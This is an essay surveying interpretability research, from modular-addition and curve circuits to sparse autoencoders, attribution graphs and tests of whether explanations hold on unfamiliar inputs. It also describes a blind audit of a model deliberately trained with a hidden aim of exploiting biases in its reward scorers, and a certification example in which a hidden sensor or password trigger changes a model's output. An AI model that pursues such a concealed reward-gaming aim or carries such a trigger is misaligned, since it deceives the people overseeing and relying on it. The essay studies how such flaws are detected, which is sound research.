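Dense models may instead already be fairly sparse underneath. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that some neurons in ordinary language models give as sparse a description of the computation as the features that autoencoders find. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that many apparent connections between features are accidents of superposition. The link between "wheel" and "nurse" in the earlier example could be one of these. If researchers could identify and remove the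 accidental connections, they might recover a sparse model from a dense one instead of training one from scratch.

Researchers could test that idea by removing the supposedly accidental tangled connections from a large model. If it performed as well as before, it could be made readable without giving up performance. If performance fell and further training couldn't restore it without bringing the tangled connections back, at least some of them were useful.

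## How far explanations reach in large networks

Nobody can yet afford to train a readable frontier model, so understanding frontier models means explaining networks that nobody designed to be understood. Researchers have explained a few tiny networks almost completely. In larger networks, they have explained only single behaviours or single layers, with less convincing ways to check their explanations.

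### Addition on a clock

One of the most complete explanations of a transformer is of a small network that adds two numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. Hours on a clock work in a similar way, so 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. The network has about 227,000 parameters and learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

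Nanda and his co-authors found that the network adds by rotating. Its method would work like this on a 12-hour clock:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. An hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the total angle. The cosine is cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*, or 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The sine is sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*, or 0.87. These belong to an angle of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.
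3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the total angle. The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock. The highest score wins.

Neighbouring answers have similar scores. On a clock with 113 hours, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several clocks that run at different speeds. If a second clock's hand moves 150 degrees an hour, the right answer scores 1 on that clock too, but its neighbours score −0.87. Over both clocks, the right answer totals 2 and no other answer totals more than 1. The real network uses five speeds.

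The researchers tested this account by substituting it for parts of the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula involving a single speed. Replacing those neurons with their formulas didn't change the accuracy and raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five speeds from the final scores made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except those five speeds reduced the loss by 70%. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible description, because the formulas worked in place of the neurons.

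Even so, the explanation fits 79 neurons less well. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, and it explains one particular trained network, not every network that can add. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work showing that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same addition task.

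The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues detect learning that held-out accuracy had missed. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on other pairs until it had been through the training data about 10,000 times. Yet the clock mechanism had been forming since about the 1,400th pass. The researchers could measure this progress only because they had already worked out how the finished network adds.

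### Curves in an image classifier

Olah thought the curve circuits of InceptionV1 had roughly passed his tests of full understanding. These circuits are part of a network built for a practical task, but they contain under 1% of its parameters.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their theory of how curve neurons work by rebuilding the circuits by hand. They set the weights of artificial curve neurons using only that theory, then showed the artificial and real neurons computer-drawn curves with different radii and orientations. The artificial neurons responded approximately as the real ones did.

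A companion article, *Curve Detectors*, reports tests of whether the real neurons detect curves. The neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii, largely regardless of colour, brightness or texture. They respond weakly to edges and angles, which are partly like curves, and they have no second, unrelated function. Many neurons in InceptionV1 do respond to unrelated things, so the curve neurons were a favourable case. Olah estimated that researchers had reverse-engineered about 30% of the network's neurons, but he doesn't claim that all of them passed the same tests.

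Even the original family of curve detectors was incomplete. Researchers later applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found more curve detectors that filled gaps in the family and weren't apparent from individual neurons.

### Who gets the drink

With language models, researchers have usually explained one behaviour at a time. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", OpenAI's GPT-2 small nearly always prefers "Mary" to "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attributed this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The main ones work in sequence:

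1. At the second "John", some heads look back to the first "John" and record its position.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads read this record and direct attention away from "John".
3. The last group, called name movers, look back at the names and copy the one they attend to most, which is now "Mary".

To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the model's output. They ran the model on a sentence with three unrelated names, saved one head's output, and inserted it into the original run along a chosen route. If the model's preference for "Mary" then fell sharply, that route mattered.

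The researchers mainly tested the circuit by comparing it with the whole model. The whole model scores "Mary" higher than "John" by 3.56 on average, which means odds of about 35 to 1. When they fixed all the heads outside the circuit at their average activity, this margin changed by 0.46, so they say the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

This figure overstates how complete the explanation is. When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A simpler circuit without them matched the full model even more closely, to within 0.1, so a close match doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

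Wang and his co-authors therefore devised a harder test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. The two margins stayed close when they removed heads at random or by type. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left the margins 3.09 apart, 87% of the original margin.

The explanation also leaves out the layers of neurons between the attention layers. The model could still do the task when any one of these layers except the first was removed, but it failed when all the later ones were removed together. The 87% therefore measures how much of one behaviour the circuit reproduces, on sentences from 15 templates, with a large unexplained part of the network still running.

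The circuit did help the researchers predict a mistake. The model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, so they repeated the other name too, by adding a sentence about Mary just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

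### Splitting a layer into features

Superposition makes neurons hard to describe one by one, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the underlying features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, define theirs as follows:

*z* = TopK(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*

Here *x* is the activity of one layer and *b* is an offset that is the same for every input. *W*<sub>enc</sub> is used to compute a reading for each feature, and TopK keeps the *k* largest readings and sets the rest to 0. *W*<sub>dec</sub> holds a direction for each feature, and adding these directions in proportion to their readings produces the reconstruction *x̂*. Training adjusts *W*<sub>enc</sub>, *W*<sub>dec</sub> and *b* to minimise the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² over a large amount of text. Earlier autoencoders kept the readings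 sparse by penalising their total size, which also shrank readings that should have been large.

The earlier example of superposition had two neurons and three features, with "wheel" at (1, 0), "female" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "tree" at (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has learned these directions, has an offset of 0, and keeps only the feature with the highest reading. If the neurons' activity is (0.9, 0.1), the readings are 0.9 for "wheel", −0.36 for "female" and −0.54 for "tree". The autoencoder keeps "wheel" and reconstructs the activity as (0.9, 0), with a squared error of 0.01. This replaces two numbers that had no meaning individually with a single reading of 0.9 for "wheel".

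A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found the network's own features. When "wheel" and "female" are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and an autoencoder limited to one active feature at a time can't represent both. If it had room for a fourth feature, it could remove the error by pointing that feature at (0.5, 0.87). A reader would then see a single concept combining wheels and women, which the network may never use as a unit. Gao and his co-authors point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features would reconstruct everything perfectly but reveal no structure.

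The largest autoencoder in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" has 16 million features and was trained on one layer of GPT-4. To see how much it captured, the researchers replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

The researchers also scored the same autoencoder on a more common measure, which compares using the reconstruction with setting the layer's activity to zero, and it reached 98.2%. Suppose the normal loss is 2.00, zeroing the layer raises it to 12.00, and using the reconstruction raises it to 2.18. The reconstruction avoids 98.2% of the increase in loss, but the remaining 0.18 may be most of the improvement from the last tenfold increase in training compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with training compute for this reason.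 That comparison is also useful for deciding whether to trust GPT-4, because the abilities that set it apart from weaker models may be in the part the autoencoder misses.

More features would help, but perhaps not enough. Larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly in those models. A curve also fitted the measurements much better if it included a minimum error that adding features couldn't remove, possibly because some of a layer's activity has no sparse structure. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggests that mapping all of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. It also says that many of the features found so far are hard to interpret, and that researchers lack good ways to check their interpretations.

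The number of features in an autoencoder can overstate how many it uses. Gao and colleagues report that an earlier autoencoder, from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, had 34 million features but only 12 million still in use. The rest had stopped responding to anything. This autoencoder may be the source of Amodei's figure of over 30 million features.

### Tracing one prompt

A list of features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs trace the intermediate steps between a specific prompt and the model's response (Willison, 2025, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*).

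To draw an attribution graph, researchers replace part of the network with a more readable stand-in built from features. They run it on one prompt, calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered later features, and discard the weak links. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a graph can show features for "Dallas" activating features for "Texas", which raise the probability of "Austin". Because the stand-in is approximate, researchers test a graph by suppressing or boosting its features in the real network.

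Willison highlights the finding that the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits, which suggests that the model has some concepts that aren't specific to any one language. This finding is more general than the circuit for "Mary" and "John", and it concerns a far more capable model.

But the graphs often fail. Anthropic's researchers estimated that they gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this was difficult to quantify. The examples they published were successes. The rate may differ for prompts they didn't choose, and even a satisfying graph can leave out part of the computation. If a bank wanted graphs for 1,000 loan decisions and had the same success rate, it would get useful ones for about 250, and those might not resemble the other 750.

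### One weight at a time

A graph covers one prompt, and a circuit covers one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could say when a single weight matters, across all the kinds of text a model was trained on. Their procedure is automatic:

1. A program sets the weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
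2. A language model reads those places and proposes up to 100 short Python functions, each of which is a rule for where the weight matters.
3. The program tests each function by restoring the weight only where the function says it matters, then only where it says it doesn't.

Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only in the text the function picks out lowers the loss to 2.001, recovering 90% of the effect. Restoring it only in the rest of the text lowers the loss to 2.009, recovering 10%. The function's score is the lower of the first percentage and 100% minus the second, which are both 90% here. A function passes if it scores at least 75% and picks out no more than half of the text. For one weight in a model of Python code, a function that only looked for the words "import" and "from" accounted for the entire effect.

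They applied the procedure to two weight-sparse models, whose training forces most weights to zero, and two ordinary dense ones. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight counts as passing only if its function did reliably well on average across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
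| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A conference abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the test on one new sample. Under the strictest test, the sparse models' rates fall by roughly half and the dense models' rates fall almost to zero. Frontier models are dense, so on this evidence hardly any of their individual weights would have a simple description. However, Pythia-70m is far smaller than frontier models, and researchers may find better units than single weights for describing dense models.

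Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have explanations, but they include parameters that are zero. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and researchers can explain 15% of the rest, they can explain 99.15% of all its weights. That figure is correct but not very informative, because the zero weights do nothing.

The functions describe when a weight matters but not what it does. They mostly check a word or its immediate neighbours, so they can't express a condition such as "inside an unfinished quotation". The method would miss a weight whose role is simple but depends on such a condition, so the true rates may be higher.

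### Looking for a planted flaw

An explanation can cover a small share of a network and still be useful if it includes the dangerous part. Researchers can test whether it does by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to find it, as Olah's team did in its auditing game.

Anthropic ran a larger blind audit in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model with the hidden aim of exploiting biases in the systems that score models' answers during training, and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

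This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that interpretability made the difference. If access had no effect and one of the four teams was going to fail, the team with less access had a one in four chance of being that team. The successful teams could also search the training data for clues, which doesn't require understanding the network.

A better experiment would give every team the same training data and randomly choose which teams could study the weights. It would also need many more teams. If access to the weights raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, researchers would need nearly 40 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

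### Explanations written by other models

Large networks have too many features for people to inspect one by one. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of the 16 million GPT-4 features would need about five years without a break, and a billion features would take over 300 years. In 2021, Olah thought automation might ultimately be crucial for larger models, though it was difficult to study at the time. Language models can now write many of the explanations, but someone has to check whether they are right.

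Plausible explanations can be wrong even when they score well on a simple measure. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated method gave a high score to the explanation that the feature is active on every use of "stop", which covers all the cases where it is active but also many where it is not. The problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, because their features become more specific.

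Newer systems also design their own experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around Claude Opus 4.1. For each component in a given circuit, the system proposes several hypotheses, tests them with experiments and revises its explanation, using about 14 tool calls. On six circuits that people had already analysed, its explanations appeared competitive with the published ones. However, a simpler version that received all the experimental results at once and wrote its explanations in a single pass did about as well.

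Agreement with the published explanations was a poor test. Claude could list specific heads and their functions in the circuit for "Mary" and "John" from memory, without being given any data. GPT-5, which judged the answers, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. The researchers then scrambled the experimental results to see whether Claude was using them. Accuracy fell sharply when they scrambled more than about 70% of the signal, so Claude wasn't relying on memory alone. With less scrambling, accuracy barely changed, either because Claude remembered the answers or because it could still detect the pattern in the remaining signal.

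The published explanations had problems too. In one small model, researchers had labelled a head as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary passages and found that it attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An automated system that disagreed with the label would have lost marks, even though it may have been right.

One proposed test needs no human answer for comparison. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good explanation should put interchangeable heads in the same group. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups for "Mary" and "John" scored 0.21, random groups scored −0.28, and the automated system's groups averaged 0.03. The system found some real structure, but much less than the experts did.

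Durán and Jongsma's objection to explanation programs applies here. If one opaque model explains another, people need a reason to trust the explainer. But they don't have to trust it if its explanation makes a precise prediction that an ordinary program can check. The per-weight functions make such predictions, so anyone can run them on new text and measure the result, regardless of which language model wrote them.

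This answer doesn't cover everything the explainer does. The share of weights that passed varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, so a weight without an explanation may simply need a better explainer. People will also need another model to search or summarise millions of explanations. Every sentence of a summary could pass its tests even if the summary left out the one feature that mattered. Automated explanation can therefore narrow the gap for questions people know how to ask, but they still have to trust the explainer not to leave out anything important.

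### Whether a short description exists

These difficulties may mean that researchers need better tools, or that large networks have no description short enough for people to use. Work on multiplication shows how hard it is to tell which is true.

After Nanda and his co-authors explained addition, other researchers studied small networks that multiply and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number. These networks seemed to use every possible clock speed, which suggested a messier and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this apparent complexity came from the method of analysis. If the fixed number is 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 corresponds to a power of 3. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. The fifth power of 3 leaves a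 remainder of 5, and so does 12, the ordinary product. This turns multiplication into addition on a clock with six hours, and when the researchers described the network in these terms, only a few clock speeds remained.

A short description existed, but nobody could see it in the usual coordinates. Failing to find a short description of GPT-4 is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one. Nobody can settle the question by computation either, because mathematicians have proved that no procedure can find the shortest description of every object.

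Some networks have no short description. If a network has memorised a million random yes-or-no answers, any complete description of it needs about a million bits, because random answers have no pattern. The same is true of many facts a frontier model stores, such as people's birthdays. It is more useful to ask whether the procedures that use these facts are short enough to understand.

Researchers could explain a series of increasingly large models to the same standard and compare the lengths of the explanations. For instance, each explanation might have to perform as well as a model trained with 90% of the original's computing power. If a model ten times larger needed an explanation only twice as long, people could hope to keep up. If the explanation also had to be ten times longer, it would be more of a translation than a summary. The GPT-4 autoencoders give an early hint of the second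 outcome, since larger models needed more features. But that result is from one method applied to one layer, and multiplication shows how much the choice of method can matter.

Researchers also need to know how well their tools find short descriptions when they exist. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention Tracr, which turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers could disguise these weights, for example by mixing the neurons together, and challenge others to recover the program. If existing methods failed on a hidden program of 1,000 lines, their failure to find a short description of a frontier model would be little evidence about the model. It would be much better evidence that no short description exists if the same methods reliably recovered much longer programs.

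## Whether explanations hold on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers check an explanation on a particular set of inputs, just as developers do when they validate a model. An explanation can therefore match the model on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones, where people often need it most. A bank may want to use an explanation of its loan model to foresee mistakes in a recession, but it can test the explanation only on the applications it already has.

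### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers usually test an explanation by interfering with the model as it runs. One method is ablation, which they used on the circuits described earlier. They switch off a component by setting its activity to zero or fixing it at its average.

Another method is activation patching, in which researchers copy a component's activity from a run on one input into a run on another and see whether the output changes. A version of it found the heads for "Mary" and "John". But patching can't detect anything that is the same in both inputs. Gao and colleagues found this when studying how their weight-sparse models track whether a variable is a set or a string. Each pair of prompts used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name.

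Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than ablation. If an explanation treats two values of a neuron as equivalent, researchers swap them, and performance should hold. They also replace the activity of every supposedly irrelevant part with its activity on some other input. Suppose one of these parts is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Ablation fixes it at its average, 0, which may not hurt performance. Scrubbing sets it to +1 or −1 at random, and if performance drops, the part is relevant after all.

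Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits fail full causal scrubbing. They argue that fixing parts at their average activity is still a reasonable test, because unnatural activity should usually hurt a circuit and rarely make it look better than it is. This argument may not hold when a program searches through many possible circuits and keeps whichever scores best.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of earlier work, shows that a circuit can do well on familiar prompts and fail on new ones. The original prompts were sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could either match the gender of the first name or choose the opposite of the second. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On new prompts of that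 kind, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that did well on the original prompts, but many of those circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on the new ones.

The same method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit for choosing the right pronoun needed about 10. These results come from small models, and the replication removed nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. According to the replication, the problem lies in the search for circuits, and it remains open whether sparse training itself is promising. One commenter suggests switching off random or deliberately awkward combinations of nodes, so that a circuit can't depend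 on one convenient combination.

### Simplified models that go wrong elsewhere

People often study a simpler version of a network to understand the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simpler version still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the model must find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. An attention head in the second layer does this by comparing lists of numbers that describe each position.

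The researchers simplified that head by keeping only the few directions in which the lists varied most, by replacing each list with the nearest of a limited number of typical ones, or by giving all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

With only four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer detail that the original needed.

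Giving all the attention to one position caused the opposite error, so someone studying this simplified version would have expected too few mistakes from the original instead of too many. The simplified version matched the original well except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the model still correctly predicted characters that the original got right. The worst case was words that had appeared earlier in the code, where simplifying one head reduced this rate to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on programming languages the model hadn't seen. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues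 in real code help identify the right bracket.

This may happen partly because the researchers chose the directions and typical lists using familiar data. More varied data might help, but a feature that matters only in rare cases can still be too weak for the simplified model to keep. Friedman and colleagues compare this with early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids. Later experiments with natural scenes revealed cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

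Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger errors. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend a different method, which patches chosen directions in a model's activity. They argue that even good explanations would count as illusions under their critics' definition. Their reply doesn't affect the results on simplified models.

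### Certifying the explanation as well

If a good score can hide a fault and an explanation can mislead, one answer is to certify both predictions and explanations. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) offers a proof that checking predictions alone is not enough. Suppose two models judge whether damaged buildings are safe to enter. They are identical, except that the second adds 5 to a building's safety score whenever a certain sensor reads 1. If the sensor reads 0 in every test case, the models have the same accuracy and confidence in testing. After an earthquake the sensor may read 1, and the second model may then call dangerous buildings safe.

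The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. The sensor never varied in the test data, so nobody could have learned its effect from those data. A tester could find the fault by setting the sensor to 1 and watching the score change, without looking inside the model. The theorem covers only checks on data like the test cases, so it excludes this one. The result is more worrying if the trigger is a secret password.

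Shakhovska and colleagues also define "explanation" narrowly in the theorem, as a sensitivity map, which records how much the score changes when each input changes slightly. They compare this map with a reference map, but the comparison can miss the fault too. If the second model adds 5 only when the sensor reads above 0.5, slightly changing the test reading of 0 has no effect, so both models have the same map on every test case. The comparison also needs a reference map that people already trust.

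A separate monitor reportedly predicted errors on climate texts up to six years ahead. But it uses only the inputs, so its success isn't evidence that certifying explanations helps.

### Predicting a failure on long lists

Gao and colleagues did use an explanation to predict failures on unfamiliar inputs. One of their weight-sparse models has to decide whether to end a list in Python with one closing bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. By tracing the circuit, they found that it works in three steps:

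1. The model marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head pays equal attention to all the text so far, so it computes the average of these marks.
3. A second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If it is, the model writes two closing brackets.

The second step is weak because an average depends on the length of the text. In an invented example, each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the inner list is longer and the text has 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of 0.05, and the model wrongly writes only one.

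The model failed on long lists as predicted, with no part of the network switched off. Its failures closely followed the activity of the channel that carries the average. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, though this doesn't prove that they use the same circuit.

The explanation also predicted an error in the other direction. In the invented example, a simple list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, so the model correctly writes one closing bracket. Putting a five-token comment before the list, with three of the tokens being unmatched opening brackets, raises the average to 4/15, or about 0.27, and the model would then write two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues fooled the real model with a comment of this kind.

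To predict that extra text would cause a mistake, researchers had to know what the model does with the opening brackets, not just that they matter. A heat map might correctly show that the brackets matter most, but it would look much the same whether the model added the marks or averaged them. If it added them, the total would be 2 in both the short text and the long one, and length wouldn't matter.

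*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a similar case in a much larger model, explaining how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line and the width of earlier lines. Attention heads compare the two, and later layers check whether the next word will fit in the remaining space. The researchers used this account to find character sequences that disrupt the mechanism.

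However, a description of the same kind of counting may hold only over a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a language model's internal character counts with an idealised helix. The helix accounted for 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. The model may represent long lines differently, so someone who checked only short lines would trust the helix too much.

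### Clues that predict without causing

An explanation can also predict behaviour without describing its cause. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In training, a model could get the right answer either by checking that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that they were properly nested. The two rules give different answers on a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested.

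Models with attention heads that tracked nesting errors in familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. But when Li and colleagues replaced the models' attention patterns with equal attention to every position, models with one type of head followed the rule less often and models with another type followed it more often. The second type of head was a sign that a model had learned the rule, even though it made the model follow the rule less often.

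This is a problem for anyone who tests explanations only by ablation. On familiar strings, the same intervention reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so the attention patterns seemed to matter little. On unfamiliar strings its effects were large, and they were only weakly correlated (0.24) with its effects on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads of the second type also attended to different positions on unfamiliar strings.

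*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) similarly shows that readable attention patterns can mislead people, because information can reach the output by other routes. Li and colleagues could still use the patterns as clues because they had hundreds of comparable models and could learn which patterns went with which rule, but nobody has such a collection for a frontier model.

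### Probes on new data

Probes are appealing as safety tools partly because they don't require a full account of how a model works. But a probe may rely on a pattern that disappears when the data change. Fomin's probes for malicious prompts did worse on datasets left out of training, and a study of a different task found the same problem.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when a language model with eight billion parameters would answer correctly. They compared probes with the model's confidence and with a method called counterfactual simulation. One task asks whether an item's price is between two limits. For that task, counterfactual simulation works roughly like this:

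1. Researchers find where the model stores the result of an intermediate step, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. They copy that stored result from a new question into several questions the model has already answered correctly.
3. If the answers change as the explanation predicts, they expect the model to get the new question right, because it seems to be using its usual method.

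The researchers then changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency. The table gives each method's AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes read the model's activity at the end of the question.

| Task and change | Probe before the change | Probe after | Confidence after | Simulation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits, new currency | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
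| Who receives an object, names from another language | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.804 | 0.694 | 0.770 | 0.810 |

The probe's performance dropped little on recalling facts, but it became nearly useless when prices were in another currency. On a reworded version of the price task, it scored 0.444, worse than guessing. Simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested. Probes trained on parts of the model known to affect its answers also tended to hold up better than other probes. This is good evidence that an explanation can help people predict errors on unfamiliar inputs.

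Simulation had only a small advantage on the exam, probably because researchers know little about how the model answers such varied questions. It also requires an existing explanation and many more runs of the model. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, and they compared methods that examine the model's internals mainly with the model's own confidence. A stronger behavioural method might be to ask each question in several ways and check whether the answers agree.

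### When it is safe to leave something unexplained

Even a correct explanation usually covers only part of a network. The main components of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out other components with another 1,217 connections. Leaving them out may be harmless for this task, but *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* notes that a component can have different functions on different inputs.

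A few of Li and colleagues' models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, which they couldn't have done by looking only at the first bracket. But on unfamiliar strings, they apparently did look only at the first bracket. The researchers suspect that the models learned this crude rule early in training and later suppressed it, but only for familiar strings. A perfect explanation of how these models handled familiar strings could therefore have omitted the rule they used on unfamiliar ones.

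How much of a network needs explaining depends on how much the unexplained part could change the output in the worst case, so no fixed percentage is enough. Suppose the explained part gives the right answer a lead of 3 points over any other. If the rest of the network can reduce that lead by at most 2 points, people can safely ignore it, even if it makes up most of the network. They can't ignore it if it can reduce the lead by 4 points, even if its average effect in tests was only 0.01 points.

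Ablation usually measures average effects, so it can't supply this limit. The proofs by Jason Gross and his co-authors account for the worst case, but only in tiny transformers. Nobody can yet calculate a useful limit for a large network over all the inputs it might receive.

### A test that would count

Without such a limit, the best evidence for an explanation would be a record of predicting failures that other methods miss. The contest proposed earlier for validation, between a team that can study a model's internals and a team that can't, could provide such a record if both teams had equal time and computing power. Each team would also have to predict what the wrong output would be. The organisers should also test the model on randomly chosen difficult inputs, because a weak model may fail on many of those anyway.

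Suppose each team makes 50 predictions, and the team with access to the internals gets 30 right while the other gets 20 right. If the teams were equally good, a gap that large would occur about one time in 20, so researchers would want to repeat the contest with other teams and models. They should also check which failures only one team found, since access to the internals adds little if the other team finds the same failures with less effort.

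Gao and colleagues' predictions were correct, but the researchers didn't compare them with guesses from people who hadn't seen the circuit. A good tester might well have tried long lists without seeing it. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list is less obvious, so that prediction is better evidence that understanding the circuit helped.
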